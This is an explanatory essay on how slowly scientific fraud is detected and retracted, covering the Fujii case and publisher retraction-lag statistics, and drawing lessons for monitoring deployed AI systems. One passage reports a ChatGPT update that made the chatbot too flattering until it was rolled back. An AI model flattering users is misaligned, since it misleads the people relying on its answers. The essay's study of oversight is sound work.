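# What Detection Delays in Scientific Misconduct Suggest About the Speed of AI Oversight

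## How a failure is noticed, reported and corrected

Scientific misconduct means inventing data (fabrication), changing or leaving out data so that the published record no longer matches the work (falsification), or presenting someone else's ideas or words as one's own (plagiarism). A paper with invented numbers looks much like a paper with real ones. It often stays in the literature for years before a journal retracts it, and some such papers are never discovered.

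Companies that release AI systems have a similar problem. A model can be released with a fault that its developer's tests missed, and many people may rely on its answers before anyone notices it. Journals have published dated notices of their failures for decades, a much longer record than AI developers have. In both fields, the question is how long an institution takes to notice a subtle failure and act on it.

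### Misconduct, error and the ways to correct a paper

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses the same three-part definition of misconduct in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), its rule for the research it funds. The rule excludes honest error. HHS had proposed to define honest error as "a mistake made in good faith", but it dropped the wording after commenters suggested it was unnecessary, according to *Research Misconduct*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

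The line between error and misconduct depends on what the researcher knew and intended. Accidentally swapping two columns of a spreadsheet is an error, while making up a column is misconduct, though the published table may be equally wrong. This distinction can slow a finding of misconduct. A reader with a calculator can sometimes show that a paper's numbers are nearly impossible, but an investigator usually needs notebooks, patient records and interviews to show that a particular person invented them.

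The first safeguard is peer review. Before publication, an editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who judge its methods and reasoning but rarely audit the underlying data. Steve Yentis, a former editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, said of peer review in the Nautilus article *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught* that detecting fraud "isn't really one of its strengths".

After publication, a journal can correct a minor flaw with a short notice. For serious flaws or misconduct, it can issue a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. The paper normally stays online, marked as retracted. A journal that has doubts but hasn't reached a verdict can warn readers with an expression of concern. These are much rarer than retractions. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counted 46,087 retractions and 2,293 expressions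 of concern at ten publishers between 1997 and early 2026. Publishers differ widely in how often they use them. The engineering publisher IEEE had 10,094 retractions and one expression of concern, while SAGE had 1,217 retractions and 467 expressions of concern.

A complaint about a paper can go to the journal's editor, the publisher's integrity staff or the author's university. Some countries also have a national office. The American one, the Office of Research Integrity, reviews universities' investigations of federally funded health research. By custom, universities investigate and journals retract. Miller (2012) explained this from the editor's side in *Retraction of articles written by Dr. Yoshitaka Fujii*. Because editors can't seize laboratory notebooks and universities can't retract papers, a serious complaint usually has to pass from one to the other.

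Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines set the usual standard for retractions. COPE wants retraction notices to appear as soon as possible. It updated its guidance in 2025 partly because of concerns about timeliness, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Retraction Watch is a news site that also built the largest public database of retractions.

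### Five dates

The life of a failure, from the moment it can do harm to the moment it no longer can, has five dates:

1. The failure enters use. For a paper, this is publication.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone reports it to a person or body with the power to act.
4. That person or body makes a decision.
5. The correction reaches the people who rely on the work.

Detection latency is the time from the first date to the second. Response latency runs from the report to the decision, or to the fix where that is the better-documented event. Retraction lag is the time from publication to retraction. It contains both latencies, along with any period in which the person who noticed kept quiet:

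retraction lag = detection latency + time before anyone reports + response latency to the retraction

Researchers can measure retraction lag easily, because journals print the dates of publication and retraction. But the total doesn't show how much of the delay came before anyone noticed a problem and how much came after. Suppose two papers are each retracted after about ten years. Nobody suspects the first for nine years, and the journal then retracts it within months. A reader complains about the second in its first year, but the editor doesn't act on the complaint for nine years. Better checking would have sped up only the first retraction.

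The second date, when someone notices the problem, is the hardest to find. That person may be a whistleblower, who reports wrongdoing from inside knowledge, or an outside checker, who finds the problem by reading the published work. Either may have had doubts long before writing them down, so the date of the first report often has to stand in for the date of noticing. The fifth date is also imprecise, because a notice on a journal's website doesn't reach a doctor who printed the article years earlier.

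### The case of Yoshitaka Fujii

Yoshitaka Fujii was a Japanese anaesthesiologist who published trials of drugs against nausea and vomiting after surgery, mainly granisetron. An investigation by the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists concluded that he faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011, according to *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers* (Dyer, 2012), published in the BMJ.

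Other specialists saw the problem early. In April 2000, *Anesthesia & Analgesia* printed a letter from three researchers in Germany that called Fujii's data "incredibly nice". The letter, *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting by Fujii* (Kranke, Apfel and Roewer, 2000), compared the number of patients who reported headaches, a common side effect, across 21 of his trials. In 13 trials the number was identical in every treatment group, and in the other eight it differed by no more than one patient per group.

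Headache counts in real patients would not match so often. Fujii himself put the rate of headache at about 10 percent. If two groups of 30 patients each face a one-in-ten chance of headache, the two counts will match exactly about one time in six. A match in a single trial means little, but a long run of matches across trials, often with more than two groups, is close to impossible. Apfel later put the odds at a few in a billion.

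The journal printed Fujii's reply beside the letter. He insisted the figures were true and asked how much evidence would count as adequate proof. *Anesthesia & Analgesia* left the matter there and published 11 more of his articles. Its later editor, Steven Shafer, called this response inadequate in Retraction Watch's *Major fraud probe of Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii may challenge retraction record* (2012). Apfel also said he had written to the US Food and Drug Administration, its Japanese counterpart and the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists. He got either no answer or a cursory acknowledgment.

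*The Fujii story* (Tramèr, 2013), a participant's account, describes how anaesthesia journals then stopped taking Fujii's papers one after another, without any of them asking for an inquiry. His last article in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* appeared in 2002, and his last in the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia* in 2005. Fujii moved to journals of surgery, gynaecology and ear, nose and throat medicine, whose editors had probably never heard of the controversy. The share of his papers published in anaesthesia journals fell from nearly all before 2000 to about a third after 2005.

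Tramèr also sat on the expert panel that wrote the first international guidelines on nausea after surgery. By the time it met in 2002, Fujii had published almost 70 randomised trials on the subject as first author, with more than 7,200 supposed patients. The panel left out all of these trials and gave no reason. At its next meeting, in 2005, it ignored the drug ramosetron because only Fujii had tested it, and no one asked about either omission.

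The experts had protected their own guidelines, but a reader outside their circle could not have known that they distrusted the work. A 2006 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, had 69 references to Fujii's papers, although its two reviewers cautioned that the benefit of granisetron looked overestimated. As late as 2012, Tang and Malone included 14 of his trials in a new analysis, and gave as one reason that the journals had not retracted his papers.

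The deadlock ended after Fujii sent a manuscript about experiments on dogs to the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia* in 2011. Miller, the journal's editor, took his doubts about the data to Fujii's employer, Toho University. The university found that the study had no ethics approval and then examined Fujii's other work. It dismissed him on 29 February 2012 because eight published studies also lacked approval. The much larger finding of fabrication came four months later.

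Meanwhile John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist who had co-written the Cochrane review, had complained to *Anaesthesia* that Fujii's work was still distorting the evidence. Yentis, then its editor, challenged him to analyse it. Carlisle compared the groups in 168 trials on characteristics recorded before treatment, such as weight. Random allocation always leaves some differences between groups, so he calculated the likelihood of differences as small as those Fujii reported. Miller notes that for 28 of 33 variables, the likelihood ranged from one in 25 to less than one in 10<sup>33</sup>. *Anaesthesia* published the analysis in March 2012.

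After that, the institutions acted within months. The *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia* posted an expression of concern about 39 articles on 13 March. In April, 23 editors jointly asked Fujii's former institutions to vouch for his studies. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists published its findings on 29 June. Its committee wrote that it was "as if someone sat at a desk and wrote a novel" (quoted in Akst, *Anesthesiologist Fabricates 172 Papers*).

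Retractions followed more slowly. The Canadian journal retracted 17 articles in September 2012 and held back another 17 until the University of Tsukuba, one of Fujii's former employers, had finished its own review. For one group of papers, the University of Tsukuba (2013) confirmed that Fujii had carried out some experiments, but it had too little data to tell whether he had done them as described. The *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* also waited for Tsukuba's review and retracted its 12 articles in May 2013.

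Three of the retracted papers show how the time divides, if the letter of April 2000 counts as the moment of noticing.

| Paper | Published | Publication to letter | Letter to retraction | Retraction lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granisetron trial, *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia* | 1994 | about 6 years | about 12 years | about 18 years |
| Granisetron trial in children, *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* | 1999 | about 1 year | about 13 years | about 14 years |
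| Study of muscle fatigue, *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* | 2003 | none: the letter came first | about 13 years | about 10 years |

Noticing the fraud took less time than acting on it. The earliest faked papers drew suspicion within about seven years, and perhaps sooner, since Kranke and his colleagues must have had doubts before they wrote their letter. Fujii was dismissed almost twelve years after that letter. Leading specialists had stopped believing him by 2002, so anyone who saw only the retraction dates might wrongly conclude that he had fooled his field for two decades.

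Tramèr attributes the delay to a lack of courage, but the institutional structure he describes seems to explain at least as much of it. Fujii's papers listed seven institutions and spanned several specialties, so no single editor or dean had a clear duty to open a case. Quietly refusing his next paper was also safe for an editor, while accusing him was risky.

Even after the decision, some journals did not retract the papers. The institutions could not vouch for 183 papers, and many accounts give that figure as the number of retractions. Retraction Watch did too, until *The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184* (2023) reported that it could find only 172. Its list still gave 172 in August 2026. (The Japanese society also judged 172 papers fabricated, but the match is a coincidence.) Letters from outsiders can prompt some of the missing retractions. McHugh and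 Yentis, in *An analysis of retractions of papers authored by Scott Reuben, Joachim Boldt* (2019), wrote to every journal that still had an unretracted paper by Reuben, Boldt or Fujii, all anaesthetists, and 16 more retractions followed.

Fujii is an extreme case, and one case can't establish how long each stage usually takes. His papers may also have done less harm than one would expect from the numbers. They favoured a 3 mg dose of granisetron over the recommended 1 mg, but Apfel had the impression that doctors in the United States had not followed them.

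### The same stages in an AI system

For an AI model, the nearest thing to peer review is testing before release. Developers ask the model questions with known answers and have people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour. Testers, like reviewers, see only a sample, and after release users will put the model in situations that nobody thought to try. The first of the five dates is the day the developer releases the model or changes one that people already use.

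The two main ways of noticing failures in an AI system after its release are post-deployment monitoring and user reports. Monitoring means watching the system's behaviour and effects, for example by scanning its outputs automatically or repeating tests on the live version. Users report problems by pressing a feedback button, writing to customer support or complaining in public. Employees and independent researchers also find faults. Reports usually end up with the developer, which investigates its own product and chooses the remedy. This avoids the slow handover between journal and university in misconduct cases, but it also means that nobody independent has to agree that the matter is closed.

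The quickest remedy is often a rollback, in which the developer replaces a faulty release with an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after a ChatGPT update made the chatbot too flattering. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, a rollback can reach all its users within hours or days, far faster than a retraction reaches a paper's readers. But a rollback can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed, and it doesn't work for a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

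A fast repair helps only after someone has noticed the failure. If a chatbot stops answering, its users complain within minutes. If it gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients, or leaves a rare flaw in the code it writes, each answer may look normal. Similarly, each of Fujii's papers passed peer review, and the pattern became visible only when Kranke and his colleagues compared 21 trials. They could do so because the trials were published. Chatbot conversations are private, and usually only the developer can compare them to find a similar pattern.

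## How long papers stand before they are retracted

Fujii's trials stayed in the literature for an unusually long time, a decade or more, before journals retracted them. In databases of tens of thousands of retractions, the typical lag between publication and retraction is about two years. The lag varies widely between publishers and between kinds of failure, and some of the published figures are less reliable than they appear.

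### The typical lag

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 107 million journal articles and conference papers from 1992 to 2021. The papers came from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that marks retracted papers with the help of the Retraction Watch database. About 31,000 of them, or one in 3,500, were marked as retracted.

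The researchers grouped the papers by year of publication and calculated the share of each year's papers that journals had later retracted. For 2021 the share was 0.12 percent, or about one paper in 830. To measure how fast it was growing, they fitted an exponential curve:

share in year *t* = share in the first year × e<sup>*g* × (years since the first year)</sup>

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate, and the share doubles every (ln 2)/*g* years. In the best fit, *g* was about 0.12 and the doubling time was 5.6 years (95 percent confidence interval 5.1 to 6.0). A constant share or a straight-line rise fitted the data much worse. Because the model uses shares, growth in the number of papers can't explain the increase. Better detection could explain part of it, but the researchers could not separate its effect from a real rise in bad papers.

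The researchers found retraction dates for more than 93 percent of the retracted papers. For papers published in the last decade of the study, the median lag was about 2.0 years, with an interval of one to three years. This figure is coarse because they subtracted the year of publication from the year of retraction. A paper published in December 2018 and retracted in January 2019 has a lag of one year, while one published in January 2018 and retracted that December has a lag of zero. The median may also rise, since journals may not have finished retracting papers from 2018 to 2021.

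In *Slaying the Undead*, Joëts and Mignon (2025) measured the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 research articles, the oldest from 1923. The median was 640 days, or 21 months. The mean was higher, at 1,045 days, because a minority of papers stood for a very long time, the longest for 81 years. Journals retracted a quarter of the articles within 285 days, but another quarter stood for more than 1,387 days, or almost four years.

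This long tail is one reason studies seem to disagree about the "average" lag. For example, *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) gives a mean of 918 days for 15,461 retracted papers published between 2012 and 2021. That is well above Joëts and Mignon's median but a little below their mean, as expected for a sample without very old papers.

The measured lag also depends on which journals are studied. *Gender disparities among authors of retracted publications in medical journals* reports a median lag of four years across 878 retractions in 131 high-impact medical journals. Half of these papers dated from 2009 or earlier, so there had been more time for late retractions to occur.

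### Ten publishers compared

Oppenlaender counted the retractions of ten large publishers and calculated how long each publisher's retracted papers had stood, using a February 2026 copy of the Retraction Watch database. The medians range from 41 days at IEEE to 1,568 days, or 4.3 years, at PLoS (the Public Library of Science, a nonprofit open-access publisher). In the table, the "middle half" leaves out the fastest and slowest quarters of each publisher's retractions.

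| Publisher | Retractions | Median lag (days) | Middle half (days) | Mean lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 | 29–60 | 64 |
| ACM | 354 | 189 | 189–189 | 200 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 480 | 378–621 | 541 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 | 139–1,368 | 1,100 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 | 264–1,400 | 1,081 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 651 | 386–1,092 | 908 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 758 | 266–1,267 | 982 |
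| SAGE | 1,217 | 818 | 422–1,217 | 1,142 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 940 | 409–1,938 | 1,465 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 1,568 | 512–2,865 | 1,825 |

Several of the medians have explanations other than how quickly publishers deal with bad papers, so they are not a reliable ranking of publishers by speed.

The figure for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) comes almost entirely from one event. In the third quarter of 2021, ACM retracted the proceedings of two conferences, which contained 347 of its 354 retracted papers. The 25th and 75th percentiles of its time to retraction are therefore both 189 days. The case began with a tip from the leaders of another conference, according to Retraction Watch's *More than 300 at once* (2022). ACM had published the proceedings of a meeting that had almost the same name as an IEEE meeting and the same dates and venue.

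#### IEEE's 41 days

IEEE's median is less than a tenth of the median for each of the eight publishers below ACM in the table. From this, Oppenlaender concludes that "retraction at scale need not be protracted" and credits a proactive policy that IEEE announced in 2019. There are good reasons to doubt this.

The policy came too late to explain most of the retractions. Leland Teschler, executive editor of the trade magazine *Design World*, reported that IEEE had retracted more than 7,300 conference abstracts, the vast majority from meetings held between 2009 and 2011, so those meetings account for more than half of all IEEE retractions.

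IEEE's notices also lack detail. Retraction Watch's staff tagged 9,526 of them, or 94 percent, as having limited or no information. Oppenlaender's tables list misconduct as the reason for 44 percent of IEEE's retractions, but nearly all of those were classified that way because of a single database code, "Breach of Policy by Author". A reader can't tell from such a notice what was wrong with the paper or when IEEE found out.

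The dates may be wrong. Retraction Watch's staff enter the earliest date they can find for a paper and for its notice. Retraction Watch's *Building The Database* (2023) warns that the date of a notice was at times "almost impossible to discern". If a publisher replaces a paper's page with an undated notice, the only date left may be close to the original publication date.

One mass retraction suggests that this is a serious problem. IEEE retracted more than 400 papers at once from a series of conferences on smart cities held between 2016 and 2018, according to an item in Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints*. The papers from 2016 and 2017 had therefore probably stood for more than a year. If each year contributed a similar number of papers, more than 260 stood that long. Yet in Oppenlaender's data, only about 80 of IEEE's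 retractions, or 0.8 percent, came more than a year after publication. Unless nearly all of the conference papers came from 2018, the database either lacks many of them or has the wrong dates for them.

Even if the 41-day figure were correct, it would mostly describe conference papers, which make up 98.4 percent of IEEE's retractions. Most of the other publishers mainly retract journal articles. The figure also leaves out the papers that IEEE has not retracted. In *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published*, Brainard (2026) reported that IEEE had published more than 2,000 papers whose titles had appeared in advertisements by suspected paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers or places on the author list). IEEE had retracted 66 of them.

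IEEE has enough retractions to distort totals for science as a whole. Nature's *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (2023) reported that conference papers made up about a quarter of all retractions to that point, and that most of those were IEEE's. Joëts and Mignon excluded conference abstracts, so their estimate of 640 days is safer for journal articles.

#### Hindawi's mass retractions

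Hindawi, a publisher of open-access journals, has the most retractions of the ten. It has retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers, compared with about four at Elsevier. Most of the retractions came in 2022 and 2023, after Wiley, a larger publisher, bought it. Investigations after the purchase found that paper mills had placed large numbers of papers in Hindawi's journals. Hindawi's retractions are also a large part of why 2023 was the first year with more than 10,000 retractions worldwide.

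The recorded reasons for these retractions are similar. According to Oppenlaender, 92 percent involve doubtful results or conclusions, 90 percent involve a third party, and 77 percent involve concerns about peer review. This suggests that investigators mostly looked for signs of an organised scheme and did not need to work out separately how each paper had gone wrong.

When a publisher retracts a group of suspect papers at once, their lags differ only because the papers were different ages when the investigation reached them. If the retractions come in August 2023, a paper from January 2022 has a lag of 19 months and one from November 2022 has a lag of nine months, even if both were equally hard to detect. Mass retractions probably explain why the middle half of Hindawi's lags spans just eight months, while Elsevier's spans more than three years.

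#### Why PLoS looks slow

At the other end of the table, PLoS retracts papers for a wide range of reasons. The most common are concerns about data (35 percent of cases) and duplicated images (33 percent). Investigators usually have to examine such problems paper by paper. PLoS also uses milder notices more than most of the other publishers do. Expressions of concern make up 15 percent of its entries in the database, and corrections another 6 percent.

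A publisher can have a high median because it is willing to reopen old cases. If two publishers receive complaints about ten-year-old papers, the one that investigates and retracts them adds a ten-year lag to its record each time, while the one that ignores the complaints keeps a low median. We can't tell from Oppenlaender's figures whether a publisher with a high median is slow or is retracting old papers that others would ignore.

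### Misconduct and honest error

Several studies of single fields compare how long papers stand before retraction for misconduct and for honest error. *Retractions in Rheumatology* (Vettori and Iudici, 2026) compares 381 retracted papers about rheumatic diseases with 15,308 from other branches of medicine. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) covers 582 papers, and *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* covers 408. All used the Retraction Watch database.

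| Field | Lag for misconduct | Lag for error | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatology | 18 months | 13 months | median |
| Other medicine | 18 months | 13 months | median |
| Brain and nervous-system tumours | 28 months | 7 months | median |
| Nursing | 17 months | 28 months | mean |

In rheumatology, retraction times for misconduct and data errors differ mostly among the fastest retractions. Journals retracted the fastest quarter of the error papers within four months, and the fastest quarter of the misconduct papers within ten and a half. One likely reason is that authors who find their own mistake can report it at once and have no reason to resist a retraction. The slowest retractions took about as long in both groups, with a quarter of the error papers standing for more than 47 months and a quarter of the misconduct papers for more than 46.

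Vettori and Iudici report a highly significant difference between the groups, but their test also included papers retracted for other reasons, which stood for a median of only five months. The test therefore doesn't show that papers retracted for misconduct and papers retracted for error stood for different lengths of time.

Across all 381 papers, the median time from publication to retraction was 18 months. Journals took more than three years to retract 31 percent of them and more than five years to retract 18 percent. The lag did not change significantly over time. It was 21 months in 2000–2009, 16 months in 2010–2019 and 17 months in 2020–2023. Some larger studies find shorter lags for newer papers, but researchers disagree about whether that reflects faster retraction.

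The gap is much wider for brain tumours, at 849 days for misconduct against 212 for error. The difference was statistically significant, but only 15 of the 582 papers fell into the error group. Gao and colleagues also defined misconduct broadly, counting any paper for which the database listed at least one of 30 reasons, including paper mills, copied images, plagiarism and missing ethics approval. They counted a paper as an error only if all its listed reasons were errors.

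Among the brain-tumour papers, the median time to retraction was 1,025 days for laboratory research, 420 for clinical research and 130 for commentaries. Papers with ten or more authors took 1,211 days, about twice as long as those with three or fewer. Gao and colleagues suggest that large teams complicate an investigation, and that laboratory studies require more checking of raw data and images.

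Their comparison of countries can mislead because the papers differ in age. Papers whose first author worked in the United States had a median lag of 3,416.5 days, or more than nine years, compared with 805 days for China and 449 for India. But about 69 percent of the American papers came out before 2015, compared with 11 percent of the Chinese ones, and a paper from 2022 can't have stood for nine years yet. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the American figure to the age of the papers rather than to slower procedures.

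In nursing the order is reversed. Papers retracted for misconduct had stood for an average of 1.42 years, and those retracted for honest error for 2.33 years. The main reason is the mass retractions of 2023, which pulled the misconduct average down. Journals retracted 271 of the 408 papers that year, and 222 of those 271 had been published only the year before.

Papers from paper mills aren't always retracted so quickly. In *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024) studied 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, small molecules that help control genes. They collected the papers in July 2021, before the wave of retractions at Hindawi. Retraction Watch's staff had linked about a third of them to paper mills. The median time from publication to retraction was 22 months for the whole set.

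### Separating the reason from everything else

The simple comparisons mix up the reason for a retraction with the paper's age, field and publisher. Joëts and Mignon tried to separate these influences with an accelerated failure time model, a method that statisticians also use to study how long patients or machines survive. In simplified form:

log(lag) = baseline + effect of year + effect of field + effect of reason + … + random variation

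Because the model works with logarithms, each effect multiplies the lag by a fixed factor. A factor of 1.5 means that the lag is 50 percent longer when everything else in the model is the same. These were the factors for some common reasons, relative to papers that journals had simply withdrawn:

| Reason | Factor | Change in lag |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with data | 1.509 | 51% longer |
| Plagiarism or duplication | 1.125 | 12.5% longer |
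| Problems with results | 1.038 | 4% longer |
| Problems with peer review | 0.969 | 3% shorter |
| Problems with references | 0.834 | 17% shorter |

Papers with data problems take about 1.56 times as long to be retracted as papers with compromised peer review (the ratio of their factors, 1.509 ÷ 0.969). If a paper with compromised peer review stood for 400 days, a similar paper with data problems would stand for about 620.

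In the model of the full sample, the lag did not differ significantly between fields. This suggests that contrasts such as the one between rheumatology and brain tumours reflect the mix of problems and the age of the papers more than the discipline. Lags were 16 percent longer when the journal or publisher had formally investigated, and papers with more authors again took longer to retract.

Because every paper in the sample was eventually retracted, the model can estimate how much longer data problems last only among retracted papers. It can't estimate how long they last among all papers with data problems, including those nobody has caught.

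According to the preprint *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* (2026), journals retract papers written with AI after about 600 days, roughly twice as fast as they retract papers from the United States and Japan, where manipulated images and data are more common.

The evidence for this is weak. The preprint compares countries and institutions that have different mixtures of problems, rather than directly comparing papers that contain AI-generated text with papers that contain manipulated images. It also gives conflicting numbers for Sichuan Normal University. The text puts the university in a group with lags of 570 to 640 days, but a table gives 1,238 days. The median lag for China, where computer-generated content is a leading reason for retraction, is 850 days.

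It is not yet clear whether journals retract AI-written papers faster than other fakes, partly because AI-written papers are newer. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so a paper written with it could have stood for little more than three years by the end of 2025. Image manipulation has been around for decades, and some papers with manipulated images stood much longer before they were retracted.

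### Do subtler failures take longer?

A subtle failure is one that a reader would struggle to notice in the paper itself. Retraction databases don't include a measure of subtlety, so the recorded reason for retraction has to serve as a proxy. The best evidence that subtle failures last longer is Joëts and Mignon's figure for data problems. Invented measurements may look ordinary, which makes them harder for a careful reader to spot than a reference unrelated to the text.

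However, the extra time could come after someone notices the problem, because an accusation about data usually takes more work to settle. Gao and colleagues say the long lag in misconduct cases is probably due to the time investigations take. Fujii's papers fit this explanation, since journals retracted them more than twelve years after the letter that exposed the pattern.

Journals had issued a correction or an expression of concern for 40 of the microRNA papers before they were retracted. The median time between the two notices was 8.9 months, so a paper often stood for much of another year after the journal had publicly acknowledged a problem.

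Easily visible failures do not always end quickly either. In rheumatology, duplication was among the slower forms of misconduct to be retracted, although anyone can see it by comparing the two papers. PLoS has the longest median time to retraction of the ten publishers, and a third of its retractions involve duplicated images. Duplication can last for years because nobody compares the papers or images. How long a failure lasts seems to depend on whether anyone is looking for it, as well as on how well hidden it is.

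These databases are also biased in the opposite direction, because they include only the data problems that somebody found. The best-disguised fabrications may never be retracted, so they would have no lag to measure. The problems that were found may be cruder than the rest. If so, the 51 percent figure understates how much longer subtle failures last.

The databases don't record when someone first raised a concern about a paper, so the time to retraction is only an upper limit on the time to detection. If the dates in Joëts and Mignon's sample are right, journals retracted half of the papers within 640 days of publication, so someone had noticed a problem with those papers by then. A quarter of the papers stood for almost four years or more, and for these the limit is too loose to show much about when someone first noticed a problem.

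## What retraction records leave out

The typical lag of about two years describes papers that journals have retracted. It leaves out papers nobody has caught, including the slowest cases, so it understates how long a bad paper usually goes unretracted. The size of the error depends on how many papers remain uncaught, which is hard to find out.

### Why the caught cases look quick

Any study of delays has to stop on some date, when some cases are still open and some failures still unfound. Statisticians call the resulting gap in the data censoring. In a trial that measures how long patients take to recover, the researchers know how many patients are still ill on the last day and can allow for them. People who study retractions don't know how many bad papers are still standing. (The technical name for this harsher form, in which the unfinished cases are missing from the data altogether, is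 right truncation.)

Epidemiologists ran into the same problem in early 2020, when they tried to measure the time between catching COVID-19 and falling ill. Only people who already had symptoms could enter the data, so the long incubation periods were missing. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes one analysis in which correcting for this raised the mean from 3.49 days to 4.69. With the correction, the quarantine needed to cover 99 percent of cases rose from 10 days to 14.

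For scientific papers, the simplest model is a constant detection rate. Each undetected failure has the same chance of discovery in the coming year, however long it has already stood. If the rate is *r* per year, then:

share caught within *t* years = 1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>

The mean time to detection is 1/*r*, and the median is (ln 2)/*r*. If *r* is 0.1 per year, the mean is 10 years and the median is 6.9 years.

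Suppose that 1,000 fabricated papers come out on the same day and that each year readers catch about 9.5 percent of those not yet caught. They catch 95 in the first year, 86 in the second, then 78, 70 and 64. After five years they have caught 393 papers, or 39 percent, and missed 607. Half of the 393 were caught within 2.2 years, so a researcher who looks only at the caught papers will report a median delay of 2.2 years. The median for all 1,000 papers is more than three times as long.

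The next table keeps the five-year limit and changes the speed of detection.

| Mean time to detection | Caught within 5 years | Median among those caught | True median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 92% | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 years | 39% | 2.2 years | 6.9 years |
| 50 years | 10% | 2.4 years | 34.7 years |

Detection is five times slower in the third row than in the second, but the median delay among caught papers is almost the same. If the detection rate is constant, that median can't exceed 2.5 years, half the length of the study. The share of papers caught does fall, so we need to know that share to tell a slow system from a fast one.

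In practice, detection rates change as a paper ages. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, studied 2,047 retracted papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Retraction was most likely about six months after publication and became steadily less likely afterward. One would expect this if some failures are easier to find than others, because the easy ones are found first. Flawed papers that survive the early years would then go undetected for longer than a constant rate suggests, and some may never be found.

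### Asking scientists about misconduct

To estimate the share caught, we need the number of bad papers, including the hidden ones. Most attempts begin with anonymous surveys of researchers.

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled the early surveys. Across seven of them, 1.97 percent of scientists admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 4.45). In 12 surveys that asked about colleagues, 14 percent knew of someone who had done so. Fanelli left out plagiarism because it doesn't distort the evidence.

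He considered the 2 percent figure conservative, since scientists have strong reasons to hide misconduct and almost none to invent it. The figure for colleagues is harder to interpret because several people may report the same incident. Three features of the surveys explained 82 percent of the variation in their results: whether they asked about the respondent or about others, whether they used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", and whether they were mailed.

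More recent summaries report similar rates. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites three meta-analyses, the latest from 2021, in which 2 to 3 percent of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and 14 to 30 percent had observed it in colleagues.

A national survey in the Netherlands produced a much higher figure. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, received 6,813 completed questionnaires. They estimated that in the previous three years, 4.3 percent of researchers had fabricated data, 4.2 percent had falsified something, and 8.3 percent had done at least one (interval 6.2 to 10.3).

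The Dutch team used randomized response for these questions. In the simplest version of this method, everyone secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads tick "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession. If 54 percent tick "yes", about 50 points come from the heads and the other four from the half who answered honestly, which means about 8 percent of researchers are guilty.

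The protection may make people more candid, but it also magnifies mistakes. In the coin version, if one respondent in a hundred ticks "yes" by accident, the estimate rises by two percentage points. Fanelli also describes a small survey of economists in which the method produced no more admissions than direct questions did. The Dutch survey's response rate was only about 21 percent at the institutions where the team could calculate one.

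Norwegian researchers reported far less misconduct than Dutch ones. For *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (2021), Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues sent out 31,206 questionnaires in 2018 and got 7,291 back. Only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of respondents admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Dutch scientists admitted misconduct some thirty times as often, but much of that gap probably comes from differences between the surveys rather than in how often scientists cheat.

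The US Office of Research Integrity paid the polling company Gallup to ask scientists whether they had seen possible misconduct. The office's *Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research* describes the survey, which covered the academic years 2003 to 2005. Gallup asked only one researcher per department, so that two colleagues would not report the same case. Nearly 9 percent of the 2,212 respondents had observed possible misconduct in those three years, according to a University of Wisconsin news report (Fisher, 2008).

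Scaled up to all researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the poll's results came to about 2,325 possible cases of misconduct a year. About 1,350 of them, or 58 percent, had been reported to university officials, according to Times Higher Education's *US research fraud poll sparks alarm*. The Office of Research Integrity saw an average of 24 cases a year. Many of the suspicions may have been wrong, and universities may have dismissed others for good reasons. Still, in about four in ten cases somebody had noticed a possible problem and nobody had told the university, so a failure can be missing from the official record even though people know about it.

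### From researchers to papers

Fanelli's 2 percent is a share of researchers, usually over a whole career, while the 0.12 percent retraction rate for 2021 is a share of papers. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that journals catch one fraud in 17. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, warn of a similar confusion in research on questionable practices, between how many researchers have used a practice and how prevalent it is.

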